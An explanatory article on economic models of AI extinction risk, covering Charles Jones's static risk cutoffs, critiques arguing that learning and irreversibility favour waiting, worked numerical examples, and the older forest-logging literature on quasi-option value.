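# Learning, irreversibility and the value of waiting in economic models of AI risk

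## What static models of AI risk calculate

Advanced artificial intelligence might raise living standards more than electricity or the internet did, but many of the researchers who build it warn that it might also cause human extinction. Some economists weigh both possibilities in a single calculation, with the tools governments already use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The result is a risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which adopting AI is still better than going without it. Such a model is static if society decides once and cannot change the decision after learning more. Critics reply that society can postpone the choice and learn more first, and that extinction is irreversible.

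The clearest static models are those of Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper, sets them out with full derivations and tables. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Both papers examine when rapid progress in AI should continue and when it should stop.

### The concepts behind the calculation

To work out what society should do, economists usually imagine a planner who chooses for everyone and wants the highest expected welfare. Expected welfare is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. Suppose the future without AI is worth 100 units and the future with AI is worth 110, but AI carries a 10% chance of extinction, which is worth nothing. Adopting AI then has an expected value of 0.9 × 110 = 99, which is less than 100, so the planner abstains. The break-even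 risk is 1 − 100/110, about 9.1%. Jones (2025) notes in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that AI companies do not bear the full consequences of the dangers they create for everyone else, so the planner's answer can be used to judge what companies do but not to predict it.

Discounting means giving future welfare less weight than present welfare. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit that arrives in 35 years counts about half as much as the same benefit today. At the same rate, a benefit of one unit a year forever is worth 1/0.02 = 50 units today.

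A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If a dam has a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance that it still stands after 50 years is e^(−0.02 × 50), or 37%. (Fifty times 2% is 100%, but a dam can only fail once, and each year's 2% applies only to the cases in which the dam has lasted that long.)

Risk aversion enters through utility, which measures how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, one more dollar becomes worth half as much to her if γ = 1, a quarter as much if γ = 2 and an eighth as much if γ = 3. When γ = 1, which is called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. When γ = 2, the first doubling adds half a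 unit, the second adds a quarter, and all later doublings together can add only one more quarter. Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, and this greatly affects the estimated benefit of making the world fifty times richer.

Jones's models do not use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, because no new evidence arrives in them. To see what the rule does, suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and has a test that raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous technologies and 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 such technologies, 18 are dangerous and set off the alarm, and 8 are safe and set it off. The probability of danger after an alarm is 18/26, or 69%. Without an alarm, it is 2/74, or just under 3%.

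### How long to run AI

In the simpler of his two models, Jones lets the planner pick one number, T, the length of time for which AI runs. Consumption per person climbs from c0 to c0·e^(gT), where g is the growth rate that AI makes possible. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the hazard rate of extinction while AI is running. Survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. With N people, a discount rate of ρ, utility u(c) and death counted as zero, expected welfare is

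e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c0·e^(gT)).

To find the best T, take a planner who has already decided on some amount of running time and is considering a little more. Each additional year brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs every person u(c). It also raises consumption by g·c, and each unit of that is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. Running longer pays as long as g·c·u′(c) exceeds δ·u(c). Dividing both by δ·c·u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

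v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

The quantity v(c) is the value of one year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population and the discount rate drop out because N/ρ multiplies both the gain and the loss, so the optimal stopping point is the same for a thousand people as for eight billion.

Jones bases the value of life today on ordinary regulatory practice. American agencies generally set the value of a statistical life at $10 million, which means that society would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of one death (Gilson 2026). A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. Jones takes consumption per person to be around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, and v(c0) = 6.

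If AI delivers growth of 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, at a hazard rate of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10, and the planner runs AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ. With today's consumption set to 1, log utility gives v(c) = 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4, which means consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2 the formula becomes v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

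| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The best-known result, that the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, is a weaker recommendation than it sounds. Under log utility, a year of life today has a utility of 6. After 40 years of AI it has a utility of 10, but the chance that humanity survives is 67%, so expected utility is 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would give 0.82 × 8, or 6.55. That achieves nearly four-fifths of the gain with an 18% chance of extinction instead of 33%.

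If the hazard rate is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches AI on, whatever the value of γ. The decision changes at a hazard rate of 1.67%, but nobody can measure the danger of AI to within a fraction of a percentage point. Jones acknowledges that his two hazard rates are "completely made up" and are meant to illustrate the trade-off.

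The value of life matters just as much. In a later paper on safety spending, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) puts American consumption per person in 2023 at around $56,000. Using that figure in the older model lowers the value of a year of life from 6 to about 4.5 years of consumption. A planner with log utility and a 2% hazard rate would then run AI for a little over five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction, whereas under the original calibration the planner would not run AI at all.

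The same formula implies that people with different incomes will disagree about AI. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5 and would gain from running AI even at the 2% hazard rate that makes the average American refuse. Attitudes to risk also divide people. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person and so may be more willing to gamble.

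### Whether to adopt AI at all

Jones's richer model avoids the made-up hazard rate by turning the question round. AI now carries a one-time probability δ of killing everyone, and the model gives the largest δ worth accepting. Let U(no AI) be total discounted welfare if the economy carries on as before, and U(AI) total discounted welfare if society adopts AI and survives. The planner adopts if U(no AI) is less than (1 − δ) × U(AI), which rearranges to a risk cutoff of

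δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI).

This is the same calculation as in the 100-and-110 example, with welfare worked out from growth, births and deaths. In Jones's calibration, consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. The death rate is 1% a year, and the discount rate minus the birth rate is another 1%, so the weight on future utility per person falls by 2% a year.

With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where 7 is the ceiling and 1/c is the shortfall from it. Living at the ceiling forever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI, the shortfall starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer. After discounting at 2% a year, it totals 1/0.04 = 25, so welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, the shortfall shrinks by 10% a year and totals 1/0.12 = 8.3, so welfare is 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

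With these numbers, larger consumption gains from AI would barely raise the cutoff. Even a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite on the day of adoption, would only eliminate the shortfall of 25 and raise welfare to 350. The cutoff would then be 7.1%, the highest that consumption gains alone can make it. Under log utility, welfare has no upper limit, and Jones finds that the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. He considers this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

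| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones's slides of October 2025 give a somewhat lower cutoff of "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3, but don't include the calibration behind it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion using a wider set of scenarios, including some in which extinction comes long after AI takes over. Their planner, under realistic risk aversion, would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and may prefer to forgo transformative AI if nobody can eliminate that risk. This result fails only if utility has no upper bound.

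The cutoffs are much higher in the columns with halved mortality. An AI that can raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease, and Jones supposes that it cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Longer lives add more years at the ceiling on utility, so the ceiling doesn't limit their value, and the planner weighs the risk to lives against longer lives. With γ = 2, living at the ceiling is now worth 7/0.015 = 467 instead of 350, and the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29.0%. Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. But Jones also considers a world with a constant number of births and no discounting, where doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

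Placing more weight on the distant future can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on how AI affects mortality. Jones lowers the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. In the singularity case with γ = 2, the cutoff then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change mortality, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every future generation also lives longer.

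Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was asked. Both figures are above the cutoffs for 10% growth with γ = 2 or 3, and far below the cutoffs with mortality halved. For a planner who accepts these estimates, the decision therefore depends on whether AI would cure the diseases that people die of. Whether the economy grows at 10% a year or infinitely fast makes little difference with γ = 3, and with γ = 2 it matters only if the risk is between 4.9% and 7.1%. According to SIEPR, Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

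All of these cutoffs rest on a questionable assumption. The planner treats the certain death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same odds in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to more conservative cutoffs.

### Where the models are static

Jones describes the run-time model as "essentially static", and the Markus' Academy (2023) summary of the online lecture he gave that May calls it static. The planner picks T, and all of the growth and danger arrive at once. T therefore measures how intensively society uses AI, although it looks like a number of years that people live through.

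The adoption model is less obviously static because people are born, grow richer and die in it indefinitely, but society still decides only once. It either adopts AI at the start and faces the entire risk at that moment, or lives without AI forever at 2% growth. It cannot wait ten years and then adopt. Jones omits this option knowingly. He says in his conclusion that it may be optimal to delay AI until the risk is lower, and that calculations like his apply once the risk cannot be reduced further.

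The models count the permanence of extinction in full, as zero utility for everyone from then on. They don't include a later decision or any new information to base it on, and adding only a later decision would change nothing in the run-time model. Suppose the planner with log utility could reconsider after 20 of the 40 years. Consumption would have risen about sevenfold, and a year of life would be worth 8 years of consumption, still below the threshold of 10. The hazard rate would still be 1%, and she would have learned nothing about it by surviving, because she knew it from the beginning. She would therefore continue to year 40 as planned.

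A second decision becomes useful when the planner does not know δ. The adoption model can handle this uncertainty only by averaging over the possible values. Suppose the one-time risk is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. Expected welfare falls linearly with δ, so the planner treats the two possibilities as a 5% risk, which exceeds the 4.9% cutoff for γ = 2, and abstains. If she could learn the true risk before choosing, she would adopt AI at 1% and refuse it at 9%.

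## The argument that a single choice overstates acceptable risk

Jones's planner cannot find out whether the risk is 1% or 9% before she chooses. Several economists think this omission matters, and their objection rests on five premises:

1. Society can postpone adopting AI.
2. Evidence about how dangerous AI is will arrive in the meantime.
3. That evidence could change the decision.
4. Society can reverse a decision to abstain, but it cannot reverse extinction.
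5. The evidence is worth more than the delay costs.

If all five are true, a planner may do better to wait even when the risk is below the static cutoff. The cutoff then overstates how much risk is acceptable for adopting AI today.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) point out that Jones's model does not include learning about risks over time. They say the same of a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which existential risk rises with consumption unless society develops new ways to reduce it. In their own model, a planner adopts a new technology sector by sector, and the longer she goes without seeing a disaster, the less likely she thinks one is. She is risk neutral, meaning she cares only about average outcomes, but she still adopts slowly because some sectors may be unable to switch back after a disaster.

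Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, say that Jones analyses a case where the risks are known. They distinguish learning by waiting, where evidence arrives as time passes, from learning by doing, where it arrives as people develop or use the technology more. Holding back now lets society stop later if it discovers that the technology is too dangerous to develop further.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised a similar objection to Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he classifies Jones's framework as static and argues that society adopts AI and learns about the likely disaster at the same time. He sketches an alternative in which society chooses again every period, and each choice affects the situation it faces in the next.

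*An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that extends Jones's model, links the objection to irreversibility. It suggests that because extinction cannot be undone, pausing may preserve option value, the value of still being able to choose later.

### A worked example

None of these critics works through the objection with Jones's own figures, so this example starts from them. With γ = 2, welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with AI if nobody dies. The rest of the example is not his. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is safe and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case adopting it carries a 40% risk of extinction. The average risk is 4%, below the cutoff of 4.9%. Adopting at once gives expected welfare of 0.96 × 341.7 = 328, which is 3 more than abstaining, so the static planner adopts.

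Now suppose the planner can wait τ years, after which she learns for certain whether AI is safe. If it is dangerous, she abstains, because adopting it would be worth only 0.6 × 341.7 = 205, compared with 325 for abstaining. If it is safe, she adopts it and gains 16.7, less what she loses by waiting.

Each year of delay reduces this gain by about 4%. Half of that is discounting. The other half comes from ordinary economic growth, which brings people closer to the ceiling on utility and leaves AI less to add. Expected welfare is therefore

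325 + 0.9 × 16.7 × e^(−0.04τ) = 325 + 15·e^(−0.04τ).

After a ten-year wait this comes to 335.1, or 7 more than adopting at once. The two options have equal value when e^(−0.04τ) has fallen to 0.2, which takes 40 years. A planner who would adopt AI if she had to decide today would therefore rather wait to learn the truth, even if that took almost 40 years.

She is so patient because adopting today gains her very little. The 90% chance that AI is safe is worth 15 units, but the 10% chance that it is dangerous loses her 0.1 × (325 − 205) = 12 units. Waiting for the evidence avoids that loss entirely.

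The same comparison shows how far the cutoff falls when evidence will arrive later. In the table below, dangerous AI carries a 40% risk of extinction, and only the probability that AI is dangerous varies.

| Years until the planner learns the truth | Highest average risk at which she should adopt at once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 2.8% |
| 40 | 4.0% |
| Never | 4.9% |

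Jones's cutoff is correct in the bottom row, where the planner never learns more than she knows now. If she will learn the truth in ten years, the acceptable risk is just over a third of his cutoff.

A static model can also lead the planner to give up on AI too soon. In the earlier case of a risk that is either 1% or 9%, the static planner abstains and gets 325. If she could wait ten years and learn the true risk, she would get 329. The static model leaves out the option of adopting AI later if it turns out to be safe enough.

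### What happens if a premise is false

If society has to choose now or never, the objection fails and the planner should adopt AI at a 4% risk. She might face this choice because a rival will go ahead without her. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped. A year would be enough if it settled whether AI is dangerous, since the planner would get 339.4 by waiting. But if the evidence takes ten years, the rival may deploy a dangerous AI long before then, and waiting will not have protected anyone.

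Waiting is also useless if it produces no evidence. A planner who waits five years and learns nothing still thinks the risk is 4%. If she then adopts, her welfare is 326.3, compared with 328 if she had adopted at once. If she waits ten years, she is richer and has less to gain from AI, so she would no longer accept a 4% risk. She abstains, and her welfare is 325.

Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that waiting may well be uninformative. In his model, the probability of noticing a harm equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so a society that does not use AI learns nothing about its dangers. He concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption.

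This argument works less well for extinction. In Jones's adoption model, society would learn that AI was dangerous only when it caused extinction. Evidence is useful only if it arrives while there are still people who can act on it. Laboratory tests and smaller accidents could provide such evidence, but only if they reveal something about the risk of extinction.

Most real evidence will be imperfect. One example is the test used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule, with alarm rates of 90% and 10%. If the alarm goes off, the planner's estimate of extinction risk rises from 4% to 20%, and she abstains. If it does not, her estimate falls to 0.5%, and she adopts. The next table compares this test with better and worse ones.

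| Chance of an alarm if AI is dangerous / safe | Average risk after an alarm | Average risk without an alarm | Welfare if the result takes ten years | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 40% | 0% | 335.1 | 40 years |
| 90% / 10% | 20% | 0.5% | 333.0 | 32 years |
| 60% / 40% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 327.0 | 5 years |
| 55% / 45% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 326.0 | None |
| 50% / 50% | 4% | 4% | 325.0 | None |

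The 90% test is almost as valuable as certainty. The 60% test is worth waiting for only if the result comes within about five years. The 55% test is informative, but even an alarm leaves the risk at 4.8%, just below today's cutoff. The planner would adopt AI whatever the result, so she has no reason to wait for it. Evidence about AI risk can justify a delay only if it is strong enough to change the planner's decision, and how strong it must be depends on how close her current estimate of the risk is to the cutoff.

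The case for waiting also weakens if society can recover from the harm. Suppose dangerous AI kills nobody, but causes a loss equivalent to five years of life at today's standard (about 30 units) before society abandons it. Adopting at once, and withdrawing the technology if it proves dangerous, is then worth 325 + 15 − 0.1 × 30 = 337, more than the 335.1 from waiting ten years for certainty.

The same thing happens in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. They multiply the expected loss from a disaster by the probability that a sector cannot go back to the old technology. If that probability is zero, the planner adopts the new technology wherever it produces more than the old one, however likely a disaster is.

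The other half of the fourth premise, that society can reverse a decision to abstain, is easier to overlook. A temporary ban might become permanent because voters get used to it or because the people who know how to build AI move on to other work. If this had a 5% chance of happening each year, the value of waiting would shrink by 9% a year instead of 4%. The planner would then wait at most 18 years for certainty, down from 40.

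The last premise is the most fragile, because the loss from delay depends heavily on how AI would affect health. The example so far assumes that AI makes people richer but not longer-lived. If it also halves mortality, as in Jones's more optimistic case, welfare with AI rises from 341.7 to 458. Adopting at once at an average risk of 4% then gives an expected welfare of 440. Even if waiting were certain to reveal the truth, the planner would wait less than two years for it.

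The reason is that people keep dying at the old rate during the delay. (Jones's fixed birth rate exaggerates the effect.) Anyone who thinks that advanced AI would soon cure cancer and heart disease should therefore be much less willing to wait than someone who expects only higher incomes, even if the two agree about the danger.

An Effective Altruism Forum post that extends Jones's work also finds that a pause can lower welfare by delaying growth. It considers a six-month pause that reduces the annual risk of running AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would otherwise deliver growth of 30% a year. The pause lowers welfare in most of the cases it examines. The planner learns nothing during the pause, so the calculations include the loss from delayed growth but not the benefit that evidence might bring.

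The worked example assumes that AI is equally useful whether it is safe or dangerous. Waiting looks better if dangerous AI is the more useful kind. According to SIEPR, Jones suspects that the world in which AI raises growth enormously may also be the one in which the existential risks are real. Suppose dangerous AI would still deliver 10% growth to any survivors, but safe AI would deliver only 4%. Adopting at once is then worth 320.5, less than never adopting. Waiting to learn whether AI is safe is still worthwhile, but the gain is smaller, with a total value of 325 plus at most 7.5.

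### Whether Jones's concession answers the objection

Jones concedes that his cutoff applies only once the risk can no longer be lowered, which answers part of the objection. If safety researchers need five more years to make AI less dangerous, his conclusion allows society to wait, though his model does not calculate whether it should. Gan adds that waiting helps only if safety research produces protection in that time, and that nobody has measured how productive this research is.

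But lowering a risk is different from learning how large it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat these as separate reasons for going slowly, and one can apply without the other. In the worked example, the planner's ten-year wait does not make AI safer. Nor does she expect the evidence to lower her estimate of the risk on average, since the estimate has a 10% chance of rising to 40% and a 90% chance of falling to zero, which still averages 4%. She gains from waiting because she can adopt AI if her estimate falls and abstain if it rises.

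A planner who followed Jones's concession exactly would see that the risk could not be lowered, apply the cutoff, and adopt immediately. She would get 328, when she could have had 335 by waiting. The concession needs a second condition, that there is no more evidence worth waiting for.

With that condition added, a cutoff works well as the last step. Economists usually solve problems with several decisions by starting from the final one and working backwards. Once the planner has no more to learn and no way of making AI safer, she faces the single choice that Jones describes, and his comparison of welfare with and without AI is the right one. In the worked example, she makes this comparison at the end of the wait. Her earlier decision about whether to wait depends on what she expects to choose then.

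The cutoff falls while she waits, however, because economic growth leaves people with more to lose and less to gain from AI. If the economy grows at 2% a year and AI again does not reduce mortality, redoing Jones's calculation with the higher consumption gives a cutoff of 4.0% after ten years, 3.2% after 20 and 2.2% after 40, compared with 4.9% today. A test result that would justify adopting AI today might therefore not justify it in 2046.

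It is also hard to know when the last step has come. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner grows steadily more confident that there will be no disaster, but she never becomes certain. If she waited until there was nothing left to learn, she would never adopt the technology. Instead, she adopts it in a given sector once the extra output outweighs the remaining expected loss.

AI is also likely to involve more than one gamble. In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) asks what would happen to a society that used these cutoffs at several turning points. If it accepted a 4.8% risk of extinction on each of ten successive AI systems, it would have a 39% chance of dying out. Jones's welfare figure of 341.7 holds only if people who survive the first system never face another such risk. If they do, the planner has to include the later gambles in her calculation before deciding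 about the first.

The static cutoff is still useful as an upper limit. If the average risk is above 4.9%, adopting AI today is worse than never adopting it, and the option to wait cannot make adopting today any better. The planner can therefore rule out immediate adoption without knowing how fast evidence will arrive. If the average risk is below 4.9%, she also has to consider how fast it will arrive.

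Even this limit fails when the evidence about a technology comes from using it and society can withdraw the technology in time. In a version of Gans's two-period model, a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period but may cause damage of 3, and the planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Considering only one period, she would adopt it if the probability of harm, μ, were below 33%. But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful, and she can abandon it in the second period if it is. Adopting is therefore worth 1 − 3μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ), which is positive when μ is below 49%, so a single-choice model understates the acceptable risk here.

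## Irreversibility and quasi-option value

Gans's planner can risk trying a technology because she can drop it if it does harm. Two 1974 papers use forests as examples to show what changes when she can't. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, begin by objecting that studies of pollution damage treat uncertain harms as certain. Their example, as Sunstein recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can keep for recreation or open to loggers. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proves that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages makes irreversible decisions too often, even if she is risk neutral. He calls this the irreversibility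 effect.

### Logging a forest

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the two models in a common form. A planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop in each of two periods. She can enlarge the developed area but never shrink it. She knows the value of development in the first period but not in the second, and she wants the highest expected total value over both. Before her second decision, she learns nothing more in one version and learns the second-period value in the other.

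Suppose logging a forest pays 10 today. In the second period, a logged forest is equally likely to bring in another 40 or to cost 40, perhaps because the trees sheltered a wild plant that breeders turn out to need. Leaving the forest alone pays nothing, and there is no discounting.

| | Log today | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, no information | 10 | 0 | Log |
| Irreversible, information arrives | 10 | 20 | Wait |
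| Reversible, no information | 10 | 0 | Log |
| Reversible, information arrives | 30 | 20 | Log |

Waiting is the better choice only when logging is irreversible and the planner will learn more later. If she will never know more than she does now, the later gain and loss cancel out on average, so she logs the forest and takes the 10. Being able to undo the logging doesn't help her, because she never gets a reason to undo it. If logging is irreversible and she will learn the truth, waiting gives her a 50% chance of gaining 40 and a 50% chance of leaving the forest alone. This is worth 20 on average, so she waits. If she will learn the truth and can also restore the forest for free, the news is just as useful after logging, so she takes the 10 today and keeps the land logged only if the news is good, for an average total of 30.

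The general proof compares two ways of taking an average. Let B(0) be the second-period benefit of a forest left standing and B(1) that of a logged one. Write V*(0) for the value of waiting when the planner learns nothing, and V̂(0) for its value when she learns the truth. Since waiting pays nothing in the first period,

V*(0) = max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]) = max(0, 0) = 0

V̂(0) = E[max(B(0), B(1))] = ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20.

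In the first line the planner picks the option with the better average, while in the second she picks the better option in each situation and then takes the average. By Jensen's inequality, the second number can never be smaller than the first. Logging the whole forest today is worth 10 in both versions, because she is stuck with the outcome whatever she learns. The prospect of information can therefore raise the value of waiting but not of logging, so it will never lead her to log a forest today that she would otherwise have left standing.

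The proof assumes that benefits are linear, so that logging half the forest brings half the gain and half the loss. The best choice is then always to log all of it or none. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose any level of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies preferences under which the effect fails.

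The proof also assumes learning by waiting, meaning that information arrives whether or not the planner develops anything. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, think this assumption is usually right for wild land. Biologists can find out whether a plant has medicinal uses without bulldozing its habitat. But an oil company that wants to know whether there is oil off the coast of California has to drill. If development is the only way to find out, the case for some development becomes stronger, and how much the planner should develop depends on how much development it takes to get an answer.

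### The definition, and what it implies

Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open that arises only because information will arrive before the planner has to choose. In the forest example it is

V̂(0) − V*(0) = 20 − 0 = 20.

In their 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. A planner who forgets that she will learn more compares 10 for logging with 0 for waiting, and wrongly chooses to log. If she had to pay a tax of 20 to log the forest today, she would compare −10 with 0 and correctly choose to wait, even without thinking about information.

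If logging paid 25 today, she would pay the tax of 20 and log anyway. The net benefit of preserving the forest would be −5, while quasi-option value would still be 20. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had disputed that quasi-option value is always positive, and Fisher and Hanemann reply that he confused it with the net benefit of preservation. They quote Arrow and Fisher, who had already accepted that an irreversible action can be worth taking. Irreversibility lowers the action's benefits, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual.

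When there are only two possible outcomes, quasi-option value is the smaller of two amounts, the expected gain from logging if logging is right and the expected loss if it is wrong. With even odds, both are 20. If the good outcome has a 90% chance, they are 36 and 4, so quasi-option value is 4. It is highest when the planner's reasons for and against logging are equally strong, and it is zero when she can't learn anything that would change her mind.

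### Risk aversion, access and the value of information

The forest planner waits even though she is risk-neutral and compares only averages. A risk-averse planner might leave the forest alone even if no information would ever arrive. Logging today gives her a total of either 50 or −30. If she counts every unit of loss double, this gamble is worth (50 − 60)/2 = −5 to her, so she refuses it. Her refusal doesn't reflect quasi-option value, because she isn't waiting to learn anything. Fisher and Hanemann add that the benefits in the model can be measured in utility instead of money. The numbers then already include risk aversion, and quasi-option value is a further reason to wait.

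Quasi-option value is also easily confused with an older idea, option value. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod asked what people would pay to keep access to something they might never use, such as a park. Economists later defined option value as the difference between that payment and the benefit people expect to get from the park. It depends on attitudes to risk, and Bishop (1982), in *Option value*, argued that it can be positive, negative or zero for a risk-averse person. It can be negative, for instance, for someone who would visit the park only in years when she has money to spare, because she would rather pay at the gate than pay every year for guaranteed access. Quasi-option value is never negative, and it exists only if a decision-maker expects to learn something.

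The expected value of information is harder to distinguish from quasi-option value. Hanemann shows that the two are distinct and that one sets a bound on the other. In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann specify that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. The forest example illustrates the difference between them.

| What logging pays today | Quasi-option value | Expected value of information | Gain from waiting instead of logging today |
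|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 20 | 0 | −5 |

The value of information is the difference between the most the planner can get with the news and the most she can get without it. If logging pays 10, she gets 20 with the news and 10 without it, so the news is worth 10. Quasi-option value is the same difference calculated as if she leaves the forest standing in both cases, so it is 20 minus 0, or 20. If logging pays 25, she does best to log at once with or without the news, so the news is worth nothing to her. Quasi-option value is still 20, because it measures what the news would be worth if she waited for it. The last column is the net value of preserving the forest, which Traeger (2014) identifies with the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use in investment theory.

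The same three quantities can be calculated for the earlier AI example, where a planner can wait ten years to find out whether AI is dangerous. Waiting is worth 335.1 if she learns the truth and 325 if she doesn't, so quasi-option value is 10.1. Without the information, her best choice is to adopt AI at once, which is worth 328. The information therefore improves her position by about 7, which is also her gain from waiting. Reporting 10.1 as the benefit of a pause would overstate that benefit by more than 40%.

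Quasi-option value is awkward to use in practice because the planner can't estimate it separately and add it to a finished cost-benefit analysis, a point on which Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman. To calculate it, she has to list the possible outcomes, their probabilities and what she would do after each piece of news, which is already enough information to decide whether to wait. The concept is most useful as a check on analysts who have replaced uncertain quantities with averages.

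In 1989 Fisher and Hanemann estimated quasi-option value in dollars for one case, using partly invented figures. A perennial wild relative of corn survives in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. They assume a 25% chance that preserving its habitat brings a benefit, of up to $6.8 billion, and a 90% chance that developing the land brings one, of up to $7 billion. The average future benefit is $3.1 billion from development and less than $0.8 billion from preservation. Quasi-option value is still $328 million, so development should go ahead now only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. About nine-tenths of the $328 million comes from the 25% chance that the plant proves useful. Fisher and Hanemann also suggest asking the planner what she would pay for information about the future benefits, assuming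 she hasn't yet developed the land.

### Which acts are irreversible

Sunstein, a legal scholar, points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If an oil project starts five years late, nobody gets the oil as early as they would have. If every act is irreversible, irreversibility is hardly a reason to avoid any particular one.

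The forest example suggests a reply. Waiting has a permanent cost too, since the planner never gets the 10 that logging would have paid today. But after waiting she can still log the forest or preserve it, and after logging she can do neither. The irreversibility that matters for quasi-option value is the loss of choices that later information might have led her to make.

The lost chance to respond to news is different from the seriousness of a harm. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but that nobody takes special precautions to protect them. A harm that lasts forever is usually worse than one that lasts a year, and a cost-benefit analysis can include that difference. Jones's models include the permanence of extinction in this way, but they leave out the lost chance to respond to news.

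Reversibility can also be a matter of degree. Cleared land can often return to its original state, and Sunstein suggests asking what that would cost. Suppose the forest planner can undo the logging for a price R, which is less than the damage of 40. Logging today is then worth 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × R, or 30 − R/2, and waiting is worth 20, so she should wait if R is above 20. If replanting costs 25, for example, she should wait even though replanting costs less than the damage.

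The problem is harder when both options may close off choices. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example, requires unrecoverable spending on equipment, while not cutting them leaves gases in the atmosphere for centuries. The judge Richard Posner sees early cuts as buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later. Others cite the same uncertainty as a reason to invest less until more is known. Sunstein thinks that climate change justifies the investment, but only after comparing the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. Irreversibility alone can't settle the matter, and in this case the cautious choice is to act early.

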